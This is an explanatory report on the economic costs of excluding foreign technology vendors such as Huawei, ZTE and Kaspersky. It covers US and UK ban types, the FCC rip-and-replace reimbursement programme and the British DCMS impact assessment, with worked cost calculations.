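# The economic costs of excluding foreign technology vendors, and lessons for AI model bans

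## How governments exclude foreign vendors, and where the costs fall

Governments can exclude a supplier they distrust through their powers to buy technology, license it and regulate the firms that run it. Since 2017 the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom and other countries have used these powers chiefly against four companies: Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telephone-network equipment; Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus firm; and DJI, a Chinese firm and the world's largest drone manufacturer. The British term for such a company is "high-risk vendor", a supplier that a government judges to be a security risk because of who controls it or how it builds its products.

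Governments that exclude a foreign vendor usually fear the leverage its home government could have over it. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) that the Russian government could compel Kaspersky to hand over customers' data, and that the company could install malicious software or withhold updates. American lawmakers now make similar arguments about Chinese AI models.

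### Seven forms, from narrow to broad

The narrowest form of exclusion keeps a product off the government's own devices. In February 2023 the White House Office of Management and Budget's *No TikTok on Government Devices Implementation Guidance* (2023) gave federal agencies 30 days to remove the video app TikTok. The order also covered computers that contractors had to use for a federal contract. Agencies could make exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, and the public could keep using the app. A ban like this is easy to undo. In August 2026 the office withdrew the order in a one-paragraph memo, *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026), after government lawyers concluded that the law no longer covered TikTok.

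A purchasing ban bars government agencies from buying a named vendor's products. In an early case, the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies in 2017 to remove Kaspersky's software, and the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2018 then prohibited the federal government from using it.

A contractor-use ban extends further, into the private sector. The government refuses to contract with firms that use the vendor's products, even in work unrelated to the contract. The US Congress passed such a ban in 2018, in Section 889 of the defence authorisation act, and it took effect in August 2020.

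Governments can also restrict how subsidies are spent. In November 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator, barred carriers from using its Universal Service Fund to buy equipment from companies it considered a security threat, initially Huawei and ZTE. The fund supports service in places that are expensive to reach. Carriers could still buy the equipment with their own money.

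When a government refuses to authorise new products, it affects every buyer in the country. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone may import or sell them in the United States, and the FCC grants no new approvals to equipment on its Covered List, which names products that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. It stopped approving new Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua equipment in 2022. *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover legacy gear* (Deng, 2026) reported that the FCC extended the block to older models in June 2026. In December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list. Two weeks later, it exempted some products that the Pentagon had cleared and explained in a fact sheet that previously approved models could stay on sale and owners could keep flying their drones (FCC, 2026).

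Earlier entries on the FCC's list mostly named companies, but the drone listing covered products by where they were made. The FCC took the same approach to consumer routers in March 2026 and to power inverters and advanced robots in July, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. An American company that designs a router at home and assembles it abroad falls under the ban along with its Chinese competitors. The FCC also keeps listed equipment out of submarine cable systems, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*.

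Governments can order companies to remove products they have already installed. In October 2022, British ministers sent legal directions to 35 telecom operators. According to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), the operators had to stop installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks immediately and remove all existing Huawei equipment from those networks by the end of 2027. They had to remove it from the network core, the central part that routes traffic, by the end of 2023.

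The broadest form of exclusion is a market-wide ban. In June 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security prohibited Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States, the first time it had used this power. People who kept the software faced no penalty, but the ban also stopped updates from 29 September 2024. Antivirus software soon loses most of its value without updates, so in practice the ban affected installed copies too.

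How much of the vendor's product is already in use, and whether the rule reaches it, is a better guide to the likely cost than how many people or firms the rule covers. The FCC's refusal to authorise new drones affects every potential buyer in the country but lets owners keep the drones they have, while the British order bound only 35 firms and made them remove working equipment.

### From the 2012 warning to the bans

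In 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives warned that Huawei and ZTE equipment posed a direct threat to American networks. Australia had similar doubts and barred Huawei from bidding on its national broadband network that year (Council on Foreign Relations, *Cyber Week Review*, 2018). American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and met their needs.

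The federal measures came between 2017 and 2020. The Kaspersky directive of 2017 was followed by Section 889 in 2018. In 2019, President Trump issued an executive order on foreign adversaries' technology, and the subsidy condition followed late that year. The Commerce Department later relied on the executive order to ban Kaspersky. Law360's *New FCC Router Rule Signals Shifting Supply Chain Approach* places the order among the tools that the FCC's list has recently begun to displace.

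In August 2018, the Australian government issued 5G guidance against vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers*). The guidance named no company, but Huawei announced within hours that it and ZTE had been excluded. According to the German broadcaster DW, ministers were following their security agencies' advice and extending the security rules for carriers to equipment suppliers. At the time, the American ban covered only government staff, agencies and contractors. According to the Financial Times, as cited by Engadget (2018), no other country had yet explicitly forbidden its private carriers to deal with the two firms.

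In 2020, the United States cut Huawei off from American semiconductor technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had believed it could manage the risk of using Huawei equipment, but concluded that it no longer could once Huawei had to rebuild its products around other chips. That year the government told operators to remove Huawei from 5G by the end of 2027, but it needed a new statute in 2021 and directions issued in October 2022 to make that binding.

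A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues from this history that the warning came early but the response came far too late, and that Congress ended up funding a $5 billion replacement programme. The committees chose the history to support action on Chinese AI models, but their point about timing holds up. Australia made its decision before its carriers had built their 5G networks, so for 5G the main effect on them was a narrower choice of supplier. Britain and the United States waited until carriers had installed the equipment.

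### Four ways a ban costs money

Removal and replacement, which the telecom industry calls "rip and replace", means taking out a vendor's installed equipment, disposing of it and installing another supplier's. Only a ban that covers installed products causes this cost directly, but a ban on updates or spare parts can force the same replacement a little later.

Excluding vendors raises prices because buyers lose the cheapest offer and the remaining sellers have less reason to keep their prices down.

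Exclusion delays services to customers when permitted suppliers cannot deliver at once or engineers have to redesign a network or product. A related problem arose in Britain in 2022, when a few operators warned that meeting two interim deadlines for reducing their use of Huawei equipment could cause outages. Ministers moved their deadline for removing the equipment from the network core from January to December 2023, and gave them three more months to cap Huawei's share of full-fibre access networks at 35 per cent.

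Firms and agencies bear compliance costs when they check whether a rule applies to them and prove that they have obeyed it. Every federal agency had to search for TikTok, including those that had never installed it. Under the FCC's newer listings, a manufacturer seeking an exemption must disclose every owner of 5 per cent or more, supply a detailed bill of materials and commit to a timetable for moving production to the United States, with quarterly updates.

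### A worked example

A hypothetical mobile operator has 100 sites, each a mast with radio equipment. Forty already have equipment from supplier A, and the other sixty are due to get equipment this year. Supplier A charges $50,000 a site and supplier B charges $60,000. All the equipment, old and new, will last until the operator retires the network in ten years.

The government declares Supplier A a high-risk vendor, forbids new purchases from it and orders the operator to replace the A equipment it already has. Supplier B raises its price to $65,000 now that its main competitor is gone. Swapping equipment on a live site costs another $20,000 in labour and disposal. B is also short of stock, so the sixty new sites open six months late and each loses $4,000 in profit.

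| Channel | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and replacement | 40 sites × ($60,000 + $20,000) | $3,200,000 |
| Higher prices: B is dearer than A | 60 sites × $10,000 | $600,000 |
| Higher prices: B raises its price | 100 sites × $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Delay | 60 sites × $4,000 | $240,000 |
| Compliance | audit and legal work | $100,000 |
| Total | | $4,640,000 |

The operator's books will show a larger number. It spends $7.3 million on equipment and labour, and the lost profit and legal work bring the apparent cost to $7.64 million. But it would have spent $3 million on equipment from A in any case, so the cost measured against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the ban, is $4.64 million. American agencies likewise assess a regulation against a baseline in which the government does not adopt it, as the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Proposed update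 to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines* explains. The calculation excludes what the operator once paid A for the forty installed sites, because that money is gone with or without the ban.

Estimates most easily go wrong in their assumptions about what would have happened without the ban, which nobody observes. Suppose that foreign sanctions had left A short of chips, and that A would have raised its price to $58,000 anyway. The second line of the table then falls from $600,000 to $120,000. Britain's 2020 decision to ban Huawei was a similar case. An estimate that ignored the effect of American sanctions on Huawei would attribute to the British ban some costs that the sanctions had already caused.

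Timing matters as well. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, publishes a manual for such calculations, and HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) uses present value: future costs or benefits converted to today's money with a yearly discount rate. The formula is

PV = C / (1 + r)^t

where C is the cost after stripping out inflation, r the discount rate and t the number of years until it falls due. At the manual's rate of 3.5 per cent, £1,000 due in five years counts as £842 today. The Treasury has since cut the headline rate to 3 per cent, according to the University of York (2026), whose researchers reviewed it, and the same £1,000 now counts as £863.

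Replacing the forty sites at B's new price costs the operator $3.4 million. If the government allows five years, the present value of that bill is about $2.93 million at a 3 per cent discount rate. The long deadline therefore saves the operator money, but it leaves the suspect equipment in place for five more years.

### Whose cost

If the government refunds the $3.4 million, the operator's loss falls to $1.24 million and the taxpayers' loss rises by $3.4 million. The grant is a transfer, which the Treasury defines as money that passes from one party to another with no good or service in return. Taxes, subsidies and fines are common examples. A transfer does not in itself make society as a whole richer or poorer, although it matters a great deal to the people who pay or receive it.

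Supplier B's price rise is similar to a transfer, although it falls outside the Treasury's definition because B delivers equipment in return. The extra $5,000 a site buys the operator nothing it would not have got for $60,000. The cost to society is $4.14 million if B is a domestic firm, because the country keeps the extra $500,000, and $4.64 million if B is foreign, because the Treasury counts only effects on the country's own residents. The main alternatives to Huawei in mobile networks, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, are foreign to both Britain and the United States, so neither country can treat their price rises as domestic transfers.

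Customers may pay too. If an operator with 20,000 subscribers passes on its remaining $1.24 million in costs, each subscriber pays $62. People near the sixty late sites also go without coverage for six months, a loss that doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Supplier A loses $3 million in sales, but its actual loss is only the profit on them. A national appraisal leaves out that profit if A's owners live abroad, but it should include the lost income of local staff and dealers who lose work when A leaves.

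So a finance ministry could truthfully report that the ban cost $3.4 million, while the operator could report $4.64 million before the grant or $1.24 million after it, and an economist could report $4.14 million. Each figure measures something different, which is seldom clear from a headline.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade body for technology companies, puts the cost of the FCC's 2026 listings at $5.3 billion over five years, and at about $7.7 billion if the FCC adopts its proposed rules (CCIA 2026). The association published these figures while arguing against those rules, and its members have an interest in a high number. Its policy blog, Project DISCO, puts the cost of the restrictions based on where a product is made at $4.4 billion, and says this cost falls on American industry and consumers. It is unclear whether extra sales by American manufacturers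 would offset any of it.

None of these figures includes the national security benefit of excluding vendors. The Treasury says analysts generally cannot put a credible monetary value on national security effects. For such cases, it recommends comparing the costs of different ways to reach the same goal, such as removal orders with two-year and seven-year deadlines.

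## Removing installed equipment: the American replacement programme

The United States government repays smaller network operators for replacing their Huawei and ZTE equipment under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in March 2020. The FCC runs the programme, whose 86 participants are mostly small phone and internet companies, along with a few public bodies such as Northern Michigan University. Congress set aside $1.9 billion at the end of 2020, but the FCC later put the reasonable cost at $4.98 billion. By June 2026 the operators had certified 53 of their 126 projects as complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

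### How the programme works

The American duty to remove equipment applies to operators that take public money, whereas British ministers sent their removal order to named operators. Under the rules in the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2021), an operator must remove its Huawei and ZTE equipment if it receives Universal Service Fund subsidies or accepts a reimbursement. The FCC made this duty conditional on Congress funding the reimbursements.

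An operator qualifies for reimbursement if it and its affiliates have 10 million customers or fewer in total. Congress raised the limit from 2 million in the same act that provided the $1.9 billion. The programme covers only Huawei and ZTE equipment that the operator obtained by 30 June 2020, the day the FCC's designation of the two companies as security threats became final.

The FCC pays costs that an operator "reasonably incurred" in removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment. Its reviewers consider whether operators normally face such a cost when they switch suppliers, how the price compares with the alternatives, and how the new equipment's capabilities compare with the old equipment's. Applicants could use estimates from an FCC price list or submit their own with supporting documents. The accounting firm Ernst & Young helps the FCC check each claim against its invoices. By late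 May 2026 the FCC had received 57,743 claims, an average of about 458 per project.

Once the FCC approves its application, an operator has a year to submit its first claim. It must then finish the whole job within a year of the first payment. The FCC can extend that deadline by up to six months at a time if the operator shows that the delay was not its fault, and can give all operators six more months if replacement equipment is in short supply. It does not reimburse work done after the deadline, as the FCC (2026) reminded operators that spring. The operator must certify that it has finished within ten days of the deadline, and then has 120 days to send in its remaining invoices before a final review.

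Congress also required that, if the money ran short, the FCC pay operators with 2 million customers or fewer first, then schools, libraries and healthcare providers that run networks, and then everyone else. If the FCC cannot pay a group in full, it pays each member the same percentage of its approved costs, and later groups get nothing. An operator that receives only part of its costs must still remove all of the equipment.

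### How $1.8 billion became $4.98 billion

| Date | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | $1.84 billion | Costs reported by 52 subsidised carriers |
| December 2020 | $1.9 billion | Money appropriated by Congress |
| Early 2022 | $5.6 billion | Requests from 96 applicants |
| July 2022 | $4.98 billion | Costs the FCC judged reasonable |
| May 2026 | $1.49 billion | Claims the FCC had approved for payment |

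The first cost estimate came from the carriers. The FCC required every carrier in the Universal Service Fund programme to report whether it had Huawei or ZTE equipment and how much it would cost to remove and replace it. According to the law firm TLP's *FCC Estimates $1.84 Billion Cost to Rip and Replace Huawei/ZTE Equipment* (2020), 52 carriers filed estimates totalling $1.837 billion, of which at least $1.62 billion appeared to be eligible for repayment. Companies outside the fund could choose whether to answer. FCC staff noted that some eligible providers might not have taken part, according to Law Street Media's *FCC Analyzes Cost of Removing Huawei and ZTE from US Networks*.

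Three months later, Congress appropriated roughly the amount estimated in the survey, before the FCC had published even a preliminary price list. Congress had widened eligibility, so in 2021 the Rural Wireless Association, which represents small carriers, urged the FCC to revise its estimate and ask Congress for more money. The FCC agreed that demand would rise but said it could still run the programme effectively.

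The applicants then asked for three times the appropriation. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC, explained the gap in a letter to Senator Gary Peters, which Eggerton described in *Telecom Networks Seek $5 Billion-Plus to Rip and Replace*. The FCC had surveyed about 50 companies but received 96 applications. Rosenworcel wrote that raising the customer limit to 10 million had added about $1.5 billion, and that inflation, supply problems and the one-year deadline had added about $2 billion. Together these account for about $3.5 billion of the $3.76 billion gap.

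A rough calculation gives a similar split. The 52 carriers in the survey expected to spend an average of $35 million each. If all 96 applicants had requested that amount, the total would have been about $3.4 billion. So the 44 extra applicants account for about $1.55 billion of the growth, and the rise in the average request to $58 million for the other $2.2 billion.

But the higher customer limit cannot explain the whole $1.5 billion. Of the 86 participants, 85 have 2 million customers or fewer, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Priority 1 Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026). When the FCC first shared out the money, these small operators received 39.5 per cent of their approved costs. If that used up the whole $1.895 billion reserved for reimbursements, their approved costs came to about $4.8 billion, leaving less than $0.2 billion of the $4.98 billion for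 larger companies. The FCC's review had cut $0.6 billion from the original requests. Even if all of that cut had come from larger companies' requests, those companies would have asked for only about $0.8 billion.

Most of the newcomers were therefore probably small operators that the survey had missed, including some outside the Universal Service Fund. Congress had also extended eligibility to schools, libraries and educational broadband providers, but the original count was the bigger source of error. To find out how much of a vendor's equipment is in use, a government has to ask every owner, including those it does not subsidise.

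The rise in the average request is harder to break down by cause. Telecompetitor's *FCC Attempts to Explain Rip-and-Replace Shortfall* quoted the FCC's public notice, which listed inflation and supply constraints since 2019, the expense of rushing the work, and programme requirements that carriers had left out of their earlier estimates. Neither the notice nor Rosenworcel's letter gave separate amounts for these causes. But Congress chose the one-year deadline, so some of the extra cost came from the programme's design.

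The FCC did not list better equipment among its reasons. Its reviewers are supposed to catch operators that use the programme to buy more capability than they had before, but they cannot make an operator buy equipment as old as what it removes. For example, Gogo, which provides internet service to business aircraft, is replacing its legacy network with a fourth-generation (LTE) one. No published figure shows how much of the $4.98 billion pays for such improvements.

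### Paying 39.5 per cent

In July 2022 the FCC approved the applications and told the small operators that it could pay 39.5 per cent of their approved costs. An operator with $10 million in approved costs had to find $6.05 million itself.

In May 2024 nearly 40 per cent of participants reported that they could not finish replacing their equipment without more government money, according to the FCC (2024). Several warned that they might have to shut down their networks or leave the programme. Some were the only mobile broadband provider in their area, so a shutdown would have left people without mobile broadband. Jessica Rosenworcel, then FCC chair, also warned that operators replacing their networks piecemeal could have trouble making old and new equipment work together.

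Sbeglia Nin reported in *FCC requests more rip-and-replace funding* that the first deadlines would fall between May 2024 and February 2025. By then the FCC had granted 64 extensions, 52 of them at least partly because of the funding shortfall.

The shutdown warnings came from companies that stood to receive the money, and the FCC repeated them while lobbying Congress to provide it. The FCC's two most recent reports to Congress describe delays, shortages and price rises but no network shutdowns. The warnings may still have been accurate, because Congress provided the money before many operators reached their final deadline.

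### The loan and the auction

In December 2024 Congress allowed the FCC to borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury, the difference between the programme's original funding of $1.9 billion and its estimated cost of $4.98 billion. The FCC borrowed all of it in March 2025 and a month later raised the small operators' allocations to 100 per cent of their original approved estimates. The first payment from the new money, on 8 May 2025, gave them another year to finish.

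The FCC used the remaining money to cover 29.79 per cent of the approved costs of Level 3, a large network company that is now part of Lumen. It had rejected Level 3's applications in 2022 for lack of funds. Level 3 must pay the rest itself and complete the work by 27 May 2027.

The FCC repaid the loan by auctioning radio spectrum. Its June 2026 auction of mobile frequencies raised $3.572 billion in winning bids, and in September the FCC returned the full $3.08 billion to the Treasury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, called the bet on the auction "a sound investment". The auction did not reduce the programme's cost, because the frequencies were a public asset. Without the programme, the government could have sold them and spent the $3.08 billion on something else.

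### Progress since full funding

The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025) listed 13 of the 126 projects as certified complete in December. Six months later the number was 53. Part of the increase came from operators that had certified completion before the 2025 money arrived. They could use it for further work but then had to certify again, so the December count left some of them out. The FCC's estimates, which include operators that had finished but not yet filed, rose from 21 per cent of projects in December to 42 per cent in June.

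June 2026 was more than six years after Congress passed the law and almost four years after the FCC approved the applications. The programme costs an average of just under $40 million per project, or $58 million per participant. Some projects cover only part of a network. Viaero, a mobile carrier based in Colorado, has 22 of the 126 projects.

These averages use approved estimates, and actual payments so far are much lower. By 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30 per cent of the $4.98 billion and less than Congress's original appropriation. Operators can submit invoices for months after they finish work, so many are still to come, and the unfinished projects may be the larger ones. But the programme could still cost less than $4.98 billion.

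Operators evidently faced obstacles besides money. The FCC had expected requests for more time to fall once it could pay in full, but in May 2026 it extended deadlines for most of the operators that had not finished. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* reported that the FCC did not plan to grant any more, but the FCC granted four more in June and four in September. The September extensions run as late as March 2027, according to the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks* (2026). Most of the other unfinished operators had until 8 November 2026. The FCC must report to Congress every 180 days, and its next report is due in mid-December.

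The share of operators reporting trouble getting replacement equipment rose from 17 to 35 per cent between the two reports. Labour shortages, bad weather and slow permits also held up work. The FCC's May extension order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), describes projects stalled by missing parts. Advantage Cellular had removed all its Huawei and ZTE equipment and was waiting for only three items, which a nationwide memory shortage had delayed. Viaero was short of antennas and power distribution units, which builders of AI data centres also want. It said a crew could not start on a site until every piece had arrived, so one late delivery could hold up several sites.

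Some unfinished projects have already met the programme's main aim. Nemont, a telephone cooperative, had removed and disposed of all its listed equipment by spring 2026 but expected to need until November to finish installing and testing its new network. The number of completed projects is therefore a poor measure of how much Huawei and ZTE equipment is still in use.

A company's statement that it has finished removing equipment does not always end the FCC's scrutiny. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for refusing to let inspectors into two of its premises. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that an internet provider in Utah later agreed to pay $11,000 after admitting that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment.

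### What the total leaves out and what it overstates

The $4.98 billion includes only the funding that eligible operators requested and the FCC approved. Companies with more than 10 million customers cannot apply, so the total omits the cost of replacing any Huawei or ZTE equipment they have. Telecompetitor noted that Level 3 and Windstream, two of the country's biggest providers, were among the applicants, although large American carriers were widely believed to have avoided Huawei. The total also excludes equipment bought after June 2020 and equipment from other companies on the FCC's list, such as Hikvision and Dahua.

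Operators may also have to pay costs above their approved estimates. The FCC raised their allocations to 100 per cent of figures from their original applications, and operators have reported price increases since then.

Replacing equipment can also harm customers. Gogo cannot run its old and new networks at the same time, so it has to switch the whole country over at once. If the switch goes badly, its customers will lose service, and their losses will not appear in the programme's costs because the FCC reimburses only the operator's own costs.

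On the other hand, the total doesn't account for the new equipment being worth more than the old. In the earlier worked example, the operator spent $3.4 million replacing equipment at 40 sites, and the old equipment was assumed to have another ten years left. Suppose it had only five. Without the ban, the operator would have spent $2.8 million in year five on new equipment from Supplier A, at $70,000 a site including labour. At a 3 per cent discount rate, that spending is worth about $2.42 million today. Replacing the equipment early therefore costs about $985,000, less than a third of the bill.

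The same correction would lower the American figure, by an amount that depends on the age of the equipment, which the FCC's reports to Congress do not give. Because of the June 2020 cut-off, any reimbursable equipment still on a tower in June 2026 was at least six years old. If such equipment lasts ten years, removing it then gave up at most four years of use. Each year of delay lowered the cost of removal in this sense, because the equipment had less useful life left.

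## The British government's estimate for restricting Huawei

The British government estimated the cost of restricting high-risk vendors before Parliament voted on the policy, whereas the United States passed its removal law before anyone had counted the equipment. *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020* (2020), an impact assessment by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), put the British cost at about £1,579 million in present value over ten years. In practice the policy was about Huawei, because ZTE had little equipment in Britain.

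DCMS compared two policies. Its preferred policy would keep high-risk vendors out of the network core and limit them in the access network, meaning the masts and lines that connect customers. Operators would buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after December 2020 and remove the rest by the 2027 deadline. In full-fibre networks, Huawei could keep a share of about 35 per cent. DCMS called this policy a restriction, although it required complete removal from 5G. The alternative, a full exclusion, would also have covered fibre and given operators only about two years to remove existing equipment.

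| Present value over ten years | Restriction | Full exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Access networks | £1,497m | £2,014m |
| Core networks | £72m | £72m |
| Reading and understanding the rules | £0.2m | £0.2m |
| Monitoring by DCMS and Ofcom, the telecom regulator | about £9m | about £9m |
| Total | £1,579m | £2,096m |
| Range | £1,533m to £1,864m | £2,050m to £2,202m |

The amounts are in 2019 prices, with a discount rate of 3.5 per cent. Before discounting, the restriction costs about £1,710 million.

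The range is narrow for such an uncertain policy because DCMS published no low estimate for access networks, which make up about 95 per cent of the cost. The low total for the restriction equals the central estimate for access networks, £1,497 million, plus the lowest figures for the core and for monitoring. In the high case, access networks cost roughly £210 million more.

DCMS acknowledged that its cost estimate might be too high. Its counterfactual was the plans operators had described during a review of the telecom supply chain that began in October 2018, but the American chip sanctions of May 2020 might have led some operators to drop Huawei anyway. Scott Petty, Vodafone UK's chief technology officer, told MPs that relying on equipment Huawei had already made would tie an operator to ageing technology for five years, according to the Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). DCMS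 did not adjust the counterfactual because it had no information on how the sanctions would have changed operators' plans.

### Counting masts

For each of the four national mobile operators, DCMS estimated how many masts the operator would have upgraded to 5G with a high-risk vendor's equipment:

affected masts = M × h × u

where M is the number of masts the operator uses, h the share with the vendor's equipment and u the share it expected to upgrade by 2025. The operators' figures are confidential, but Petty gave MPs two of them for Vodafone: it had 18,000 base stations, a third of them with Huawei equipment. If Vodafone had planned to upgrade 60 per cent by 2025 (an invented share), the number of affected masts would be 18,000 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 3,600.

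Even where a mast had no 5G equipment yet, the operator would have to remove working 4G equipment. Early 5G networks depend on 4G because a phone uses both signals at once. Howard Watson, BT's chief technology and information officer, told the same hearing that the 4G and 5G equipment therefore had to come from one supplier. DCMS counted the cost of removing and replacing the Huawei 4G equipment, plus the extra cost of buying 5G equipment from the new supplier.

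For masts that already had Huawei 5G equipment, DCMS also counted the full price of new 5G equipment, then reduced the cost to reflect the age of the old equipment. The American figure of $4.98 billion does not include this correction. Full exclusion would affect the same number of sites as restriction but would cost £517 million more, because operators would remove equipment with more of its life left.

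DCMS described the correction only for masts that already had 5G. For other masts, it apparently counted the full price of new 4G equipment as a cost of the policy, even if the old equipment was near the end of its life.

The third cost was higher equipment prices. DCMS assumed that losing Huawei as a competitor would raise prices by 12.5 per cent for every operator, including those that had no plans to buy from Huawei. Huawei's customers would pay about 25 per cent more in total, because the other suppliers were already more expensive. If 5G equipment in the Vodafone example costs £40,000 a mast, the general price rise adds £5,000 at each of the 10,800 masts due for an upgrade, or £54 million. Switching away from Huawei adds another £5,000 at 3,600 of those masts, or £18 million.

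The general price rise therefore affects far more masts than the ban does, and DCMS took its estimate of the rise from a single operator. It checked the estimate against an OECD rule of thumb that prices rise by 15 per cent when regulation limits some suppliers' ability to sell. The 15 per cent figure is an average from studies of regulatory reform in general, so it is weak evidence about a market with three large suppliers.

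### Fibre and the network core

For full fibre, DCMS counted homes and businesses instead of masts. It treated Openreach, the BT subsidiary with the largest network, separately and grouped the smaller builders together. A new supplier's fibre equipment works alongside existing equipment, so DCMS included no removal costs, only the extra cost of switching from Huawei and the same 12.5 per cent general price rise. Huawei had about 45 per cent of this market, but only about a tenth of British households had full fibre at the time.

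The core estimate is the only large calculation in the assessment that an outsider can repeat, because DCMS used public market data.

| Step | Low | Best | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global sales of mobile core equipment, 2018 and 2019 | $14.1bn | $14.1bn | $14.1bn |
| British share of global sales | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Fixed-line core sales as a share of mobile | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| British core sales, both years, at $1 = £0.77 | £230m | £315m | £415m |
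| Share from high-risk vendors | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Equipment to replace | £30m | £75m | £150m |
| Present value | £29m | £72m | £145m |

In the best case, 1.7 per cent of $14.1 billion gives $240 million of mobile equipment. Adding 70 per cent for fixed lines brings the total to $407 million, or about £315 million. A quarter of that is about £79 million. DCMS used £75 million, and the difference seems to come from rounding each year's figure. It then discounted the £75 million by one year, dividing by 1.035 to get £72 million.

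DCMS used only two years of sales because operators replace core equipment every three to five years. It assumed they would install nothing from Huawei after January 2020, when the National Cyber Security Centre published its advice. By the deadline of January 2023, only equipment from 2018 and 2019 would be left to remove.

The weak point in the estimate is the vendors' market share. Huawei had about 15 per cent of British core networks, while Huawei and ZTE together had 35 per cent of the global mobile core market. DCMS used the global share as its upper limit because earlier official advice might have kept Huawei out of British cores. But DCMS's counterfactual assumed that official advice would continue, so the lower share fits better and gives an estimate of £29 million. BT and Vodafone had also said publicly that they would keep Huawei out of their cores.

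DCMS assumed that switching core suppliers would have no material cost. The work was slower than planned. BT warned that it might miss the original core deadline and blamed pandemic lockdowns, according to Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*.

### The break-even test

DCMS estimated some of the benefits but gave no total, because it did not know what share of them to attribute to the new powers. Instead, it used a break-even analysis to calculate how large the benefits would have to be to equal the cost.

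Most of the benefits it considered came from three uses of 5G that it thought people would adopt only on secure networks: remote medical examinations (£3.1 billion), remote health monitoring (£3.3 billion) and self-driving cars (£3.8 billion). Together they were worth £10.2 billion in present value between 2020 and 2029. DCMS divided the cost by that sum:

£1.6 billion ÷ £10.2 billion = 16 per cent

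The policy pays for itself if it produces at least 16 per cent of those benefits. Full exclusion would have to produce at least 20 per cent.

DCMS then added the benefit of depending less on Huawei. It considered a scenario in which operators suddenly had to remove all Huawei access equipment in 2029, after the new networks were complete, perhaps because of sanctions, the company's collapse, a serious fault or a security incident. Removal would cost £4.6 billion without the restriction and £0.4 billion with it. The saving of £4.2 billion has a present value of £3.1 billion, and including it lowers the break-even share for the restriction to 12 per cent. The break-even share for full exclusion is then 16 per cent.

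The evidence behind these percentages is thin. DCMS relied partly on a report by Ericsson, a Huawei competitor, which found that worries about data security and privacy were among the main barriers to 5G. It also cited a survey for the chipmaker Qualcomm in which 58 per cent of respondents said 5G would not spread widely without strong security. Neither source measured whether removing one supplier would persuade hospitals or carmakers to use 5G. DCMS accepted that these uses also needed innovation, skills and finance, and that 4G could support some of them.

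Most of the £10.2 billion benefit also comes at the very end of the period. When DCMS assumed that the three uses would come two years later, the benefit fell to £1.96 billion, about equal to the highest cost estimate for the restriction and less than that for full exclusion. The estimate leaves out benefits after 2029, so a longer period would have made the policy look better.

Delay is a bigger problem for the test. DCMS's sources expected the two health uses to be worth about £2.65 billion a year by 2025. DCMS moved that date to 2028 because it expected the Huawei decisions to delay 5G by three years. It counted the later benefits but not the loss from waiting for them. Yet if the policy is responsible for only 16 per cent of the benefits, the other 84 per cent would have arrived on time without it. Delaying that part of the health benefits by three years loses about £6.7 billion before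 discounting, four times the measured cost. Someone who doubts the health figures can dismiss that loss, but would then have to dismiss the break-even result too, because it depends on the same figures.

DCMS also counted what the policy would save in a forced removal as if that removal were certain. If benefits from new uses of 5G are left out, the £3.1 billion saving covers the £1.6 billion cost only if the chance of a forced removal in 2029 is at least just over half. That is a high probability, although the sanctions of May 2020 had just shown how quickly a supplier's position could change. The same figures also count against full exclusion, which costs £517 million more than restriction and would save only about £300 million more even if a forced removal were certain.

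DCMS put no value on preventing espionage or sabotage, the main purpose of the powers. That omission is the best argument for using a break-even test, but DCMS did not work out how much espionage or sabotage the policy would need to prevent. It tested the policy against medical appointments and self-driving cars instead.

### What the estimate left out

DCMS expected the policy to delay 5G by two to three years and full fibre by about one, but did not count what these delays would cost operators or customers. It also left out the cost of redesigning networks and running new procurement exercises, which it thought would be small, and the cost of outages. Petty told MPs that replacing all the equipment at a site would shut the site for two to three weeks, compared with a day or two for adding 5G to the existing equipment.

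The assessment also excludes the written-off value of the Huawei equipment that operators would remove. This is sound because the operators had already spent that money and DCMS had counted the cost of the replacements.

DCMS removed the unit cost tables from the published document to protect operators' confidential data, so nobody outside government can check the £1,497 million estimate.

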